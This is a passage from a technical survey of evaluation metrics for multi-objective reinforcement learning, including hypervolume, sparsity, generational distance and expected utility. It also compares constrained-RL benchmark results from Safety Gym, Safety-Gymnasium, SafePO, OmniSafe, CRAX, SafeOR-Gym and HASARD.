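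Rescaling the objectives does not change how hypervolume ranks sets, provided the reference point is rescaled too. Guerreiro and colleagues assume this condition when they say that rescaling preserves the ranking, so their claim is consistent with the warning by De las Heras Molins and colleagues that the normalisation scheme can have a large effect. With the reference point at (−2,−2), A beats B by 37 to 36. If the second objective is multiplied by ten and the reference point moves to (−2,−20), both scores become ten times larger and A still wins. If the reference point stays at (−2,−2), B wins by 252 to 244. Normalising by the range of the observed results has the same weakness as the tenth-of-the-range rule, since both depend on which algorithms are compared. Researchers who apply hypervolume to language models have even less basis for choosing a scale and reference point, because reward-model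 scores often have no natural zero.

### Central and extreme solutions

Researchers have long disagreed about which part of the front hypervolume favours. In *Theory of the Hypervolume Indicator*, Auger, Bader and colleagues (2009) found published claims that it prefers convex regions, that it prefers the boundary, and that it spreads solutions well. De las Heras Molins and colleagues say that it is biased towards the centre. Single points show this bias when the reference point is nearby. Among outcomes that sum to 6, (3,3) covers an area of 9 from a reference point of (0,0), while (1,5) covers only 5. From (−5,−5), the areas are 64 and 60, so most of the relative advantage is gone.

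For two objectives, Auger and colleagues study where a fixed number of points should lie on a known front to maximise hypervolume. On a straight front, the best points are evenly spaced. On a curved front, as the number of points grows, their density along the first objective's axis approaches a value proportional to $\sqrt{-f'(x)}$, where $f'(x)$ is the slope of the front. The density therefore depends only on the slope, whether the front bulges outward or inward.

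Measured along the curve, this density is highest where gaining one unit of one objective means losing one unit of the other. It is about a third lower where the trade-off is four to one. On a symmetrical, rounded front, the one-to-one point is in the middle, which explains the apparent bias toward the center. But changing an objective's units moves that point. If the reference point is rescaled too, the same solutions still maximize hypervolume, so the same policies can look central on one plot and peripheral on another.

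Maximizing hypervolume can also exclude the ends of the front. If a tiny loss on one objective brings a disproportionately large gain on the other at one end, so that the front is vertical or flat there, the arrangement of points with the highest hypervolume leaves out that end for any finite reference point. A standard test problem with the front $f(x) = 1 - \sqrt{x}$, where both objectives are costs between 0 and 1, has such an end at $x = 0$. The other end is certain to be included only if the reference point's first coordinate is above 3, but the tenth-of-the-range rule would set it at 1.1. An algorithm that maximizes hypervolume may therefore leave out policies that would suit a user who cares about one objective above all.

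Calculating hypervolume also takes much more computation as the number of objectives grows. With two objectives, a computer only needs to sort the points and add up the strips. With more, the typical method slices the region along one objective and solves a smaller problem for each slice, so each added objective multiplies the work by roughly the number of points. Guerreiro and colleagues report that the general problem is #P-hard, so nobody expects an exact method that stays fast for any number of objectives. Random sampling gives an approximation, but its accuracy can also depend on the reference point. *R2-based Hypervolume Contribution Approximation* (2018) used random sampling on sets with five objectives to estimate how much each solution adds to the total. On triangular fronts, the estimates became far worse as the reference point moved away from the worst corner of the front, but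 it has to move that way for the extremes to count.

### Sparsity, distance and the number of solutions

Hypervolume does not show whether a front is dense enough for a user to make fine adjustments. Sparsity is supposed to fill that gap. For $n$ undominated outcomes and $m$ objectives, Hayes and colleagues, who credit the measure to Xu and colleagues (2020), define it as

$$\mathrm{Sp}(S) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\left(v_j^{(i)} - v_j^{(i+1)}\right)^2,$$

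where $v_j^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th value in the sorted list for objective $j$. In A, each objective has two gaps of 2. The four squared gaps add up to 16, and dividing by $n-1 = 2$ gives 8. B has no gaps, so the formula divides zero by zero.

Published definitions of sparsity differ. De las Heras Molins and colleagues describe it as an average distance, but their formula squares the gaps, and they normalise the returns before applying it. Adding (15, 0.5) to A raises its sparsity from 8 to 38.75 with squared gaps, but only from 4 to about 6.2 with unsquared gaps. Sparsity values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both the formula and the scaling match.

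The added point also shows that sparsity can penalise an improvement. The larger set contains everything in A and one more undominated outcome, so it is better by definition. Hypervolume, measured from (0,0), rises from 13 to 18, but sparsity becomes nearly five times worse. Conversely, the set $\{(1,\,1.01),\ (1.01,\,1)\}$ has an almost perfect sparsity of 0.0002, although (3,3) dominates both of its points. An algorithm can lower its sparsity by filling the gaps in its front or by losing the ends, and a reader cannot tell which happened from the sparsity value alone.

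Units matter more for sparsity than for hypervolume. If the second objective of A is multiplied by ten, its sparsity becomes 404, and 400 of that comes from the second objective. Gaps in the first objective then hardly affect the result. Sparsity also depends on the number of solutions. On a straight front with fixed ends and even spacing, adding enough solutions to halve every gap divides sparsity by four. With more than two objectives, it becomes unclear which outcomes count as neighbours, because the formula sorts each objective separately and two outcomes can be next to each other in one list but far apart in the others.

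The number of undominated solutions is simpler and less informative. An algorithm that finds a hundred poor trade-offs beats one that finds a single excellent policy. Distances to the true front are more useful where that front is known. Generational distance averages the distance from each solution found to the nearest point on the front. Inverted generational distance starts from the front $P$ instead:

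$$\mathrm{IGD}(S) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{\mathbf{p}\in P}\ \min_{\mathbf{s}\in S}\lVert \mathbf{p}-\mathbf{s}\rVert.$$

The direction of measurement can change which set scores better. If the true front consists of (1,5), (4,4) and (5,1), A has a generational distance of 0.47 and B has 0, because its one solution is on the front. The inverted version gives A 0.47 and B 2.11, because B is far from both ends. *Benchmarking MOEAs for solving continuous multi-objective RL problems* (2025) applies both distances and hypervolume to reinforcement learning, but warns that most such indicators come from deterministic problems and may miss qualities such as robustness to changing conditions. A more basic problem is that the true front is rarely known. Among the benchmarks Hayes and colleagues list, it is known for small tasks such as Deep Sea Treasure but not for the simulated walking and swimming robots.

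### Expected utility

Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, argue that a comparison should measure what users get from a set of policies, and propose two metrics for this. Expected utility is the average, over possible users, of the best utility that each can obtain from the set. If users combine objectives in a weighted sum, it is

$$\mathrm{EU}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\left[\max_{\mathbf{v}\in S}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}\right].$$

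Let $w$ be the weight on the first objective and $1-w$ the weight on the second. B gives every user a utility of 4. Users with $w$ below one half choose (1,5) from A and get $5-4w$, and the others choose (5,1) and get $1+4w$. Utility from A ranges from 3 to 5 and averages 4 if $w$ is uniformly distributed.

Although A and B tie, the half of users with $w$ below one quarter or above three quarters are better off with A, and the rest are better off with B. If all users had weights between one quarter and three quarters, A would score 3.5 and B 4. The metric therefore depends on the assumed distribution of users, and *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends it when a good prior over users' utility functions is available.

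The second metric, maximum utility loss, looks at the worst-served user instead of the average one:

$$\mathrm{MUL}(S) = \max_{\mathbf{w}}\left(\max_{\mathbf{v}\in S^*}\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v} - \max_{\mathbf{v}\in S}\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}\right).$$

Here $S^*$ is the optimal set or, since that is usually unknown, the combined results of all the algorithms being compared. A and B both have a maximum loss of 1, A with a user who weights both objectives equally and B with a user who cares about only one. To compute this metric, we must decide which users are possible, but not how likely each one is.

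Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, measure instead how many users lose out. Their "abandoned preference mass" is the share of weights for which a set provides less than 90% of a baseline set's utility. It is 30% for A with B as the baseline, and about 28% for B with A as the baseline. They concede that this figure is computed from the same fronts as expected utility, so it describes a loss differently but does not explain it.

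### Whether the user gets the best policy

The maximum in the formula for expected utility stands for a choice: every user receives the policy in the set that suits them best. De las Heras Molins and colleagues object that a preference-conditioned policy guarantees nothing of the kind. The user supplies weights, the network produces some behaviour, and a better outcome elsewhere in the set is of no help. Both Bonin and colleagues and *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) use a version that avoids this assumption:

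$$\mathrm{EU}_{\text{achieved}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\left[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}^{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}}\right],$$

where $\mathbf{v}^{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}}$ is the return that the agent actually earns when it receives the weights $\mathbf{w}$. Four invented agents show the difference:

| Agent | Best in set | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Gives each user the best point of A | 4 | 4 |
| Confuses the two objectives, giving (5,1) to users who want (1,5) and the reverse | 4 | 2 |
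| Always produces (3,3) | 3 | 3 |
| Always produces (4,4) | 4 | 4 |

The original version gives the same score to the agent that confuses the objectives and the one that obeys. The achieved version gives them different scores and ranks the confused agent below one that always produces (3,3). It also counts failures that hypervolume and sparsity exclude. If an agent responds to some weights with (1,1), those two metrics leave that outcome out because (3,3) dominates it, but users with those weights still receive it. According to *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, such poor outcomes are more visible in expected utility for this reason.

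Neither version measures whether the agent responds to preferences. An agent that always produces (4,4) scores as well as one that gives each user the best point of A, and agents that ignored preferences scored well in experiments by de las Heras Molins and colleagues. This matters if the user needs to be able to change the agent's behaviour later, but not if the outcome is the only concern.

The objection is weaker when an algorithm returns a list of separate policies with their returns, because a user or a program can pick the best one. But the returns are estimates, and the highest estimate tends to be too high. If three policies all have a true utility of 3, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 3.85. Hayes and colleagues advise evaluating the policies again in separate, thorough tests before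 choosing one.

The selection method can also be part of the algorithm, so *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) reports expected utility and maximum utility loss in two ways. In one, the agent follows the best stored policy for the user's weights. In the other, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted value under any stored policy at each step.

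Another assumption is that the utility function applies to average returns, since $\mathbf{v}$ is an average over episodes. This makes no difference for weighted sums, but it does for thresholds. The policy in the previous section that broke its limit of 25 in one episode out of ten had an average cost of 20. If utility is 1 within the limit and 0 above it, the utility of the average cost is 1, but the average utility of the episodes is 0.9. Hayes and colleagues give the example of medical patients, who experience the result of their own treatment, not the average. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) observes that all metrics then in use for multi-objective algorithms were designed for the utility of averages, and calls for new ones for single outcomes.

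### Geometry or value to users

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls the utility-based approach the most prevalent formalism in multi-objective reinforcement learning, and Rodriguez-Soto (2026) also finds that most methods use it. Yet according to de las Heras Molins and colleagues, hypervolume is arguably the metric researchers report most often. Much of the field therefore evaluates agents by the shape of a Pareto front, even though it trains them to maximize users' utility.

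The argument for hypervolume is strongest when we know only that users prefer more of each objective. Any point on the Pareto front could then be someone's favourite, so a metric should give credit for all of them. Expected utility with weighted sums can give some of them no credit. Removing (3,3) from A leaves its expected utility at 4, although a user who needs at least 2 of each objective now has no acceptable policy. Hypervolume from (0,0) falls from 13 to 9. Uniform weights are also less neutral than they look, because their effect depends on the objectives' units. If the second objective is multiplied by ten, a weight of one half on each makes the second count ten times as much relative to the first as before. The expected utilities of A and B, which were equal, become about 25.7 and 22, although no policy has changed. Hypervolume would rank the sets as before if the reference point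 were properly rescaled.

The case for utility is that hypervolume corresponds to no real quantity, so a user cannot tell whether an increase of 5 is worth having, as Hayes and colleagues point out. A new solution at the far end of the front may add a lot of volume but interest no user, while one that fills an important gap may add very little. For example, adding (3.5, 2.9) to A raises its hypervolume only from 13 to 13.95, but for a user who needs at least 3.5 of the first objective, it raises the attainable amount of the second from 1 to 2.9. Researchers also often know something about users' utility. If the objectives are goods with market prices, utility is a weighted sum, and policies in the inward bends of the front are useless to everyone, however much volume they add. Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) conclude that researchers should use what is known about the user's utility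 to decide which policies count as a solution, rather than assume that the solution is the Pareto front. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) takes the milder view that geometric metrics help researchers see which method performs better but give the end user little information.

Hypervolume is itself an expected utility for a particular population of users. Each user demands a minimum level of each objective, drawn uniformly at random from the box between the reference point and (5,5), and is satisfied only by a policy that meets both demands. The probability that a set contains a satisfactory policy is then its hypervolume divided by the area of the box. With the reference point at (0,0), A satisfies 52% of users and B 64%. With it at (−5,−5), A satisfies 88% and B 81%. A overtakes B because moving the reference point away adds users who demand much of one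 objective and almost nothing of the other, and A's extreme solutions suit them.

Choosing a reference point therefore involves an assumption about users, just as choosing a distribution of weights does, but the assumption is much harder to notice. This is a reason to prefer expected utility when real prices or stated preferences are available, using a utility function that fits them and, for a preference-conditioned policy, the returns the policy actually achieves. Without such information, hypervolume has the advantage that it never ranks a better set below or level with a worse one, which expected utility under weighted sums can do, as the removal of (3,3) showed. If the hypervolume ranking then changes between two plausible reference points, the change is due more to the assumed users than to the algorithms.

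The geometric approach can also make the assumption explicit. *The Hypervolume Indicator Revisited* (Zitzler, Brockhoff and Thiele, 2007) develops a weighted version in which some regions of the outcome space count for more than others. *Articulating User Preferences in Many-Objective Problems by Sampling the Weighted Hypervolume* (Auger, Bader and colleagues) observes that ordinary hypervolume already contains a specific preference, and uses the weights to replace it with the user's own. In terms of the random demands, the weights specify how common each kind of user is.

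## Experiments on constrained tasks: Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and later suites

Before 2019, researchers tested constrained algorithms on tasks of their own choosing and scored them in different ways, so the results were hard to compare. That year, Ray and colleagues at OpenAI released Safety Gym as a common set of tasks. Later suites have kept many of its conventions, including separate reward and cost signals, graded difficulty and often the cost limit of 25.

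### One episode in Safety Gym

Safety Gym combines three robots, three tasks and three levels of difficulty into 27 environments. Point, the simplest robot, moves on a flat plane and has one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels with separate motors and must coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it must also learn to walk. In the Goal task, the robot visits a series of positions. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is lit, and in Push, it moves a box to a series of positions.

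Five kinds of object can produce a cost: hazards (circular zones on the floor), vases (fragile blocks that a robot can knock around), pillars (fixed obstacles), wrong buttons, and gremlins (moving objects). The nine level-0 environments contain none of these and are meant for debugging. The other 18 make up the benchmark. Level 1 has some dangerous objects and level 2 has many.

With the Point robot on the Goal task at level 1, an episode goes like this:

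1. The simulator places the robot, the goal, the hazard zones and one vase at random. The layout is new in every episode, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.
2. The policy receives readings from the robot's motion sensors and from a simulated lidar, which detects goals, hazards and vases separately.
3. The policy outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, one for turning and one for driving.
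4. The simulator advances by one step. It returns a small reward if the robot has moved towards the goal and a bonus if it has arrived.
5. The simulator also returns a cost of 1 if the robot is inside a hazard zone and 0 otherwise. The zones don't block the robot, so the quickest path may lead straight through them.
6. When the robot reaches the goal, a new goal appears somewhere else and the rest of the layout stays as it was.
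7. After 1,000 steps the episode ends. A robot that spent 40 of them in hazard zones has a cost of 40, which is 15 over the limit.

Point and Car complete 30 such episodes before each update of the policy, and Doggo completes 60.

Hitting the vase has no effect on the score at level 1, although vases do carry a cost at level 2. A level 1 robot can therefore knock the vase across the room and still have a perfect safety record. That is reasonable for an easy task, but it illustrates a limit of all the experiments in this section. Each agent is scored on the same cost it trained on, and the simulator computes that cost without error. The results can rank algorithms by how well they keep a known cost below a limit, but they don't measure damage that the cost leaves out. The algorithm that ranks highest may be no better than the others at avoiding that damage.

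### The first baselines

Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms. TRPO and PPO ignore cost. TRPO limits how far each update can change the policy, to a range called the trust region, and PPO achieves a similar effect with simpler calculations. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian add a Lagrangian penalty to these algorithms. The fifth, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), searches the trust region for the update with the highest estimated return among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. It therefore calculates a new penalty for every update, while the Lagrangian methods adjust the previous one slightly.

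These are the averages over the 18 environments at the end of training, with three seeds per environment and each figure relative to unconstrained PPO:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO earned more than three times as much return as PPO-Lagrangian, but its excess cost was still 59% of PPO's. Under the rule that any agent over the cost limit is worse than any agent within it, the Lagrangian methods win clearly. They gave up a lot of return to do so, especially in crowded environments. PPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 0.354 at level 1 to 0.126 at the more crowded level 2.

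CPO's failure was a surprise. Ray and colleagues state that it contradicts the 2017 paper that introduced the algorithm, which also had Achiam as its first author. They think approximation errors kept CPO above the cost limit in virtually all of the environments, and infer that these environments are harder than those in earlier tests of CPO. The Lagrangian methods also rely on approximations, but their penalty keeps rising while the measured cost is too high, so later updates can correct earlier errors. The original CPO experiments also used a learned predictor of failures to shape the cost, which the Safety Gym version left out.

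None of the constrained algorithms earned a useful return with the Doggo robot while staying within the cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian's average return was 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.054. CPO reached 0.552, but with a violation of 1.065, so it exceeded the limit by more than the agent that ignored cost. The difficulty seems to lie in learning to walk while satisfying the constraint. Without the constraint, PPO and TRPO learned to walk and earned high returns, and the Lagrangian methods found safe policies with useful returns in several of the Point environments. A likely explanation is that a robot that cannot yet walk well can lower its cost most easily by staying where it is, and then never gets the practice it needs.

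### Safety-Gymnasium and SafePO

Safety Gym ran on the MuJoCo physics simulator through mujoco-py, a Python interface that received no updates after 2021. A team led from Peking University rebuilt the tasks directly on MuJoCo and released them in 2023 as Safety-Gymnasium. The new version is easier to install and, according to *Safety-Gymnasium*, renders images twice as fast on an ordinary processor. The team also adjusted the Point and Car robots, which used to shake excessively, so scores from the old and new versions are not strictly comparable.

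The new suite has several kinds of task that Safety Gym lacked:

- In the velocity tasks, standard simulated bodies such as an ant, a humanoid and a swimmer move forward under a speed limit.
- In the Circle tasks, the robot earns reward by following a circle that lies partly outside the permitted area.
- In the multi-agent tasks, several agents each control some of the joints of one body.
- In a set of tasks with two robotic hands, one hand throws a ball and the other catches it, while a joint in the forefinger has to stay within half of its normal range.
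- In the vision tasks, the agent receives camera images.

The same team released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms that includes a few unconstrained ones for reference. They ran these on 54 tasks, of which 40 were navigation tasks, six were velocity tasks and eight were velocity tasks with several agents. The comparison therefore did not cover the vision tasks or the robotic hands. Four of the single-agent tasks show how much the results vary (each cell gives return, then cost, and the limit is 25):

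| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant under a speed limit | 5,900 / 944 | 3,222 / 5 | 3,117 / 14 |
| Point, Goal, level 1 | 26.3 / 48 | 12.5 / 38 | 20.5 / 27 |
| Doggo, Circle, level 1 | 41.6 / 829 | 32.0 / 12 | 27.7 / 31 |
| Doggo, Goal, level 2 | 42.0 / 123 | 0.06 / 0 | 0.03 / 0 |

The velocity tasks were fairly easy. PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 98% lower than PPO's and its return 45% lower, and the constrained algorithms differed little. Averaged over the six tasks, all of them kept their cost within the limit, as *Safety-Gymnasium* reports, but this did not hold on every task. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost averaged about 24 but was 60 on the humanoid.

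Navigation was much harder. In the published table, PPO-Lagrangian was within the limit on 25 of the 40 navigation tasks and CPO on 15, but some policies met the limit while earning almost no return. On Doggo's level-2 Goal task, most of the constrained algorithms had a cost of zero, and all of them had a return below 0.3, compared with 42 for PPO. Four years after Safety Gym, the Doggo problem was still unsolved on that task. On Doggo's Circle task, however, PPO-Lagrangian kept 77% of PPO's return at less than half the permitted cost, so Doggo can learn to move safely when the boundary is simple but has trouble with scattered obstacles.

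SafePO also contains algorithms from families that Safety Gym had not tested. PCPO first takes the step that most improves the return and then projects the result back to the nearest policy that seems to satisfy the constraint. FOCOPS computes the ideal next policy under the constraint and then trains the network to imitate it, which avoids CPO's computationally intensive matrix calculations. CUP, like PCPO, takes a reward step and then corrects it, but with less computation. PCPO had lower average cost and lower average return than CPO.

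The other main finding is that PPO-Lagrangian's cost swung widely during training, spending more time than CPO's both far above and far below the limit. The version with a PID controller earned similar returns and went far above the limit less often, which supports Stooke and colleagues' case for the controller. The Lagrangian method stayed within the limit on seven of eight multi-agent tasks, and the multi-agent version of CPO did so on four.

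SafePO's developers also ran other people's implementations of the same algorithms. On Point's level-1 Goal task, CPO's cost was 1.99 times the limit in OpenAI's published code and 1.10 times the limit in SafePO, with almost the same return. On the humanoid velocity task, both versions stayed within the limit, but OpenAI's achieved 5% of PPO's return and SafePO's achieved 71%. At least part of the reason for CPO's poor results in 2019 may therefore have been the code and its settings.

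### The same tasks in OmniSafe

OmniSafe is a larger library that also uses the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Its developers publish results for 20 algorithms on 14 of these tasks, after 10 million training steps and with a limit of 25. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* includes two families of algorithms that SafePO lacks.

The first is state augmentation. Sauté adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's observations, so the policy can behave more carefully as the budget runs out. In the navigation tasks with buttons, this approach mostly led to negative returns.

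The second is early termination, which ends the episode as soon as the agent reaches its cost limit. Its PPO and TRPO versions were the only algorithms in the table whose average cost was at or below 25 on all eight navigation tasks, and their returns were among the best. On Point's level-2 Goal task, the TRPO version had a return of 8.6, while TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 4.6 at a cost of 26. But in ten of the 16 navigation results for the two early-termination methods, the cost is exactly 25.00 with no variation, which almost certainly means that the test episodes also stopped at the limit. If so, the simulator enforced the limit instead of the policy, and the comparison with algorithms that had to finish their episodes is unfair. A real system would have the same protection only if someone could measure the cost as it accumulated and shut the system down safely.

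OmniSafe also has results for P3O, which adds a penalty for exceeding the limit and increases the penalty's weight while the violation lasts. P3O exceeded the limit on all eight navigation tasks, with returns between −2.1 and 1.6.

### CRAX

The next large comparison used CRAX, a suite that Tomilin and colleagues released in June 2026 to make such experiments faster. CRAX runs both the simulator and the training on a graphics processor, and at its peak it simulates 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium. P3O came first in the comparison, which took two weeks on one graphics processor. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that it would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

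CRAX has eight tasks with three levels each. Goal, Push, Circle and Velocity descend from Safety-Gymnasium, mostly in harder versions. The other four are new:

- Height: a humanoid walks under a low ceiling, which drops from 1.30 metres at level 1 to 1.00 metre at level 3.
- Pathway: a two-legged walker has to place its feet between hazard zones.
- Lift: a six-legged robot walks while holding two, three or four of its feet off the ground.
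- Reach: a robot arm touches a target without passing over hazards.

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and seven cost-aware methods for 500 million steps, with ten seeds each. A win in the table below means the highest return among the methods with a cost below 25. There are 24 combinations of task and level.

| Method | Treatment of cost | Wins | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | penalty weight grows during violations | 8 | 71% |
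| FOCOPS | imitates the ideal constrained update | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | switches between reward and cost | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | adjustable penalty | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | none | 2 | 12% |
| PPO-PID | adjustable penalty with a controller | 1 | 79% |
| PPO-Cost | fixed penalty | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Sauté | agent observes its remaining budget | 1 | 25% |

CRPO is the simplest of the constrained methods. It takes a step that improves the return when the estimated cost is within the limit, and one that reduces the cost otherwise. In one episode of the level-1 Goal task, PPO drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while CRPO went around most of them and reached 31. Averaged over seeds, CRPO's return on this task was 9% below PPO's, and its cost was 25, compared with 100 for PPO. Avoiding hazards can therefore reduce the return only slightly when there is enough space to go around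 them.

No method is best on both measures. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit in only one of 24 settings, with a cost of 25.3, but its return was often low. On the level-3 Goal task its return was 7, while P3O reached 56 and also stayed within the limit. PPO, which ignored cost, reached only 26 on that task, so its return is not an upper bound for constrained methods, although Safety Gym's normalised scores can give that impression. FOCOPS did well on navigation and on the robot arm but barely learned to walk. Its return on the level-1 Pathway task was 877, compared with 9,137 for P3O, and that result still counts towards FOCOPS's 83%.

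The number of wins is a crude measure. One of P3O's eight wins is a return of 0.1 on the hardest Lift task, where every method that stayed within the limit practically failed. PPO's two wins come from settings where its cost happened to be below 25. Small differences in cost near the limit also affect the count. On the level-1 Goal task, FOCOPS had the highest return, but its cost was 25.1, so the win went to PPO-Lagrangian at 24.9. If wins had been scored with a limit of 26, three would have gone to a different method. FOCOPS and CRPO would have had five each, PPO-Lagrangian one, and P3O still eight.

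P3O's lead is therefore fairly robust within CRAX, but it is hard to reconcile with the OmniSafe results. The two comparisons differ in their tasks, code and settings, and the CRAX experiments trained for 50 times as many steps. The published figures do not show which difference is responsible. PPO-Lagrangian's results also differ between the two. It stayed within the limit on three of OmniSafe's eight navigation tasks, but in 96% of settings in CRAX. A ranking from one suite is thus weak evidence about the ranking in another, even when both use simulated robots, hazard zones and a limit of 25.

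An agent that incurs a cost of exactly 25 in every 1,000-step episode accumulates 12.5 million units of cost over 500 million training steps. That doesn't matter in a simulator, but it rules out training a real robot in the same way.

Learning from images was much less successful. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on 64-by-64-pixel images from either a camera on the robot or one watching it from outside. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful. Since even PPO, which ignores constraints, failed on these tasks, the failures mainly reflect the difficulty of learning from images and provide little evidence about how well the methods handle constraints. On the other three tasks (Goal, Push and Circle at level 1), every method earned less reward from the robot's own camera than from the usual sensor readings, and less again from the outside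 camera. The constrained methods also kept within the limit less reliably.

Another experiment tested whether agents could learn the task first and safety afterwards. PPO trained without a constraint for half of the steps, and a constrained method then continued from its policy. This helped on the hardest version of Pathway, because agents that trained with the constraint from the start were too cautious and left much of their budget unused. On the hardest version of Reach, all the constrained methods except FOCOPS finished above the limit. Tomilin and colleagues suggest that policies trained without a constraint struggle to adapt on that task. Gradually raising the difficulty worked better there and improved the results of every method except PPO-PID.

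### SafeOR-Gym and planning problems

All these suites consist mainly of robots that move around, and a violation usually means that the robot was in the wrong place or moved incorrectly. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) instead provides nine industrial planning tasks, including running a chain of warehouses, blending fuels, scheduling maintenance and expanding a power grid. In one task, the agent decides which of five power generators to run in each hour of a day and how much each should produce. The reward is the negative of the financial operating cost. The safety cost comes from breaking technical rules, such as the minimum time a generator must stay on or the maximum speed at which its output can change.

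Most of these tasks have no randomness, so a conventional optimisation program can calculate the best plan that satisfies every constraint. This is an advantage over the robot suites, where nobody knows how much return a perfectly safe policy could earn. Ramanujam and colleagues call a task reasonably solved if an algorithm gets within 35% of the optimal reward with a cost below 25. They tested eight algorithms on eight cases, including a version of the maintenance problem with random breakdowns. At least one algorithm reasonably solved five of the cases: inventory, both versions of maintenance, the generators, and a grid with batteries. None solved fuel blending or the two factory-scheduling problems, probably because a small change in the agent's decision can make a plan impossible, for example if a machine is still busy, and the consequences may only appear several steps later. Algorithms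 that improve a policy through many small adjustments are badly suited to this.

To rank the algorithms, Ramanujam and colleagues treat return and cost as two objectives. They first discard every algorithm that another one beats on both. They then rescale reward and violation to between 0 and 1 within each task, giving $\tilde{R}$ and $\tilde{C}$, and compute

$$S_\alpha = \alpha \tilde{R} - (1-\alpha)\tilde{C}$$

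for 101 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The algorithm that scores highest for the largest share of these values is the best performer on the task. TRPO-Lagrangian did best overall. It survived the first step in seven of the eight cases, was the best performer in three and met the cost limit in five, more than any other algorithm.

The procedure avoids choosing a single weight, but it ignores the cost limit, and the rescaling can hide serious violations. Suppose algorithm X has a reward of 100 and a cost of 300, and Y has a reward of 60 and a cost of 0. If only these two are compared, each wins for 50 of the 101 weights and they tie at 0.5. Adding an algorithm Z with a reward of 0 and a cost of 5,000 lowers X's rescaled cost from 1 to 0.06, assuming the rescaling covers all the algorithms tested. X then wins for 87 of the weights, although neither X nor Y has changed and X's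 cost is 12 times a limit of 25. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling can favour high-reward methods in this way. They also report how often each algorithm met the limit, which is more useful for assessing safety.

In 2019, Ray and colleagues expected off-policy algorithms, which store and reuse past experience, to be promising, because an agent without stored experience has to keep repeating unsafe actions to learn from them. In SafeOR-Gym, however, the three off-policy algorithms each met the cost limit in only one or two of the eight cases. Ramanujam and colleagues suspect that cost estimates based on old data fit the current policy poorly.

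In CRAX, an off-policy Lagrangian method did better. It met the limit on all four tasks where Tomilin and colleagues tested it, and on the level-1 Height task it earned a reward of 4,988, compared with 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian. On two other tasks it was too cautious and earned less. Neither comparison is conclusive, because both mainly measure the finished policy, while the prediction was about harm during training.

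### HASARD and first-person vision

In Safety Gym, the lidar identifies hazards for the agent, whereas a robot with a camera would have to recognise them. Safety-Gymnasium's vision tasks require this, but their hazards either stand still or follow fixed paths, and the robot moves only across a flat floor. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) therefore introduces six tasks built on the engine of the video game Doom, which is also much faster than a full physics simulator. The agent sees a first-person image of 160 by 120 pixels with a 90-degree field of view, which leaves much of its surroundings out of sight.

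| Task | Source of reward | Source of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | delivering weapons to a base | carrying too much |
| Remedy Rush | collecting health items | picking up poison |
| Collateral Damage | hitting distant moving targets | harming neutral characters |
| Volcanic Venture | collecting items on platforms | standing on lava |
| Precipice Plunge | descending into a cave | damage from falls |
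| Detonator's Dilemma | blowing up barrels | harming anyone nearby, including itself |

Several of these tasks require the agent to predict what will happen. In Collateral Damage, a rocket takes time to arrive, so the agent has to predict where both the targets and the neutral characters will be when it lands. In Detonator's Dilemma, one exploding barrel can set off others. The cost also depends on severity, whereas in Safety Gym it is 0 or 1, so a longer fall incurs a higher cost than a short one. In Armament Burden, an overloaded agent also moves more slowly, which lowers its reward, so even an algorithm that ignores cost has some incentive to avoid overloading.

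The harder levels add new problems as well as more obstacles. At level 1 of Armament Burden, the whole map is visible. Level 2 adds obstacles that hide the weapons and the base. Level 3 adds worthless items that increase the load, and acid pits that a heavily loaded agent may not be able to jump across. Tomilin and colleagues designed all six tasks so that an agent can always avoid every cost. A policy with a positive cost has therefore either failed to find safe behaviour or used its budget to earn more reward. Lowering the limit towards zero would help distinguish these two cases.

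## Experiments on multi-objective tasks: MO-Gymnasium and related suites

MO-Gymnasium, a suite released by Felten and colleagues, is the closest multi-objective counterpart to Safety Gym. It copies the interface of Gymnasium, the standard Python library for reinforcement learning tasks, except that the agent receives a vector of rewards after each action instead of a single number.

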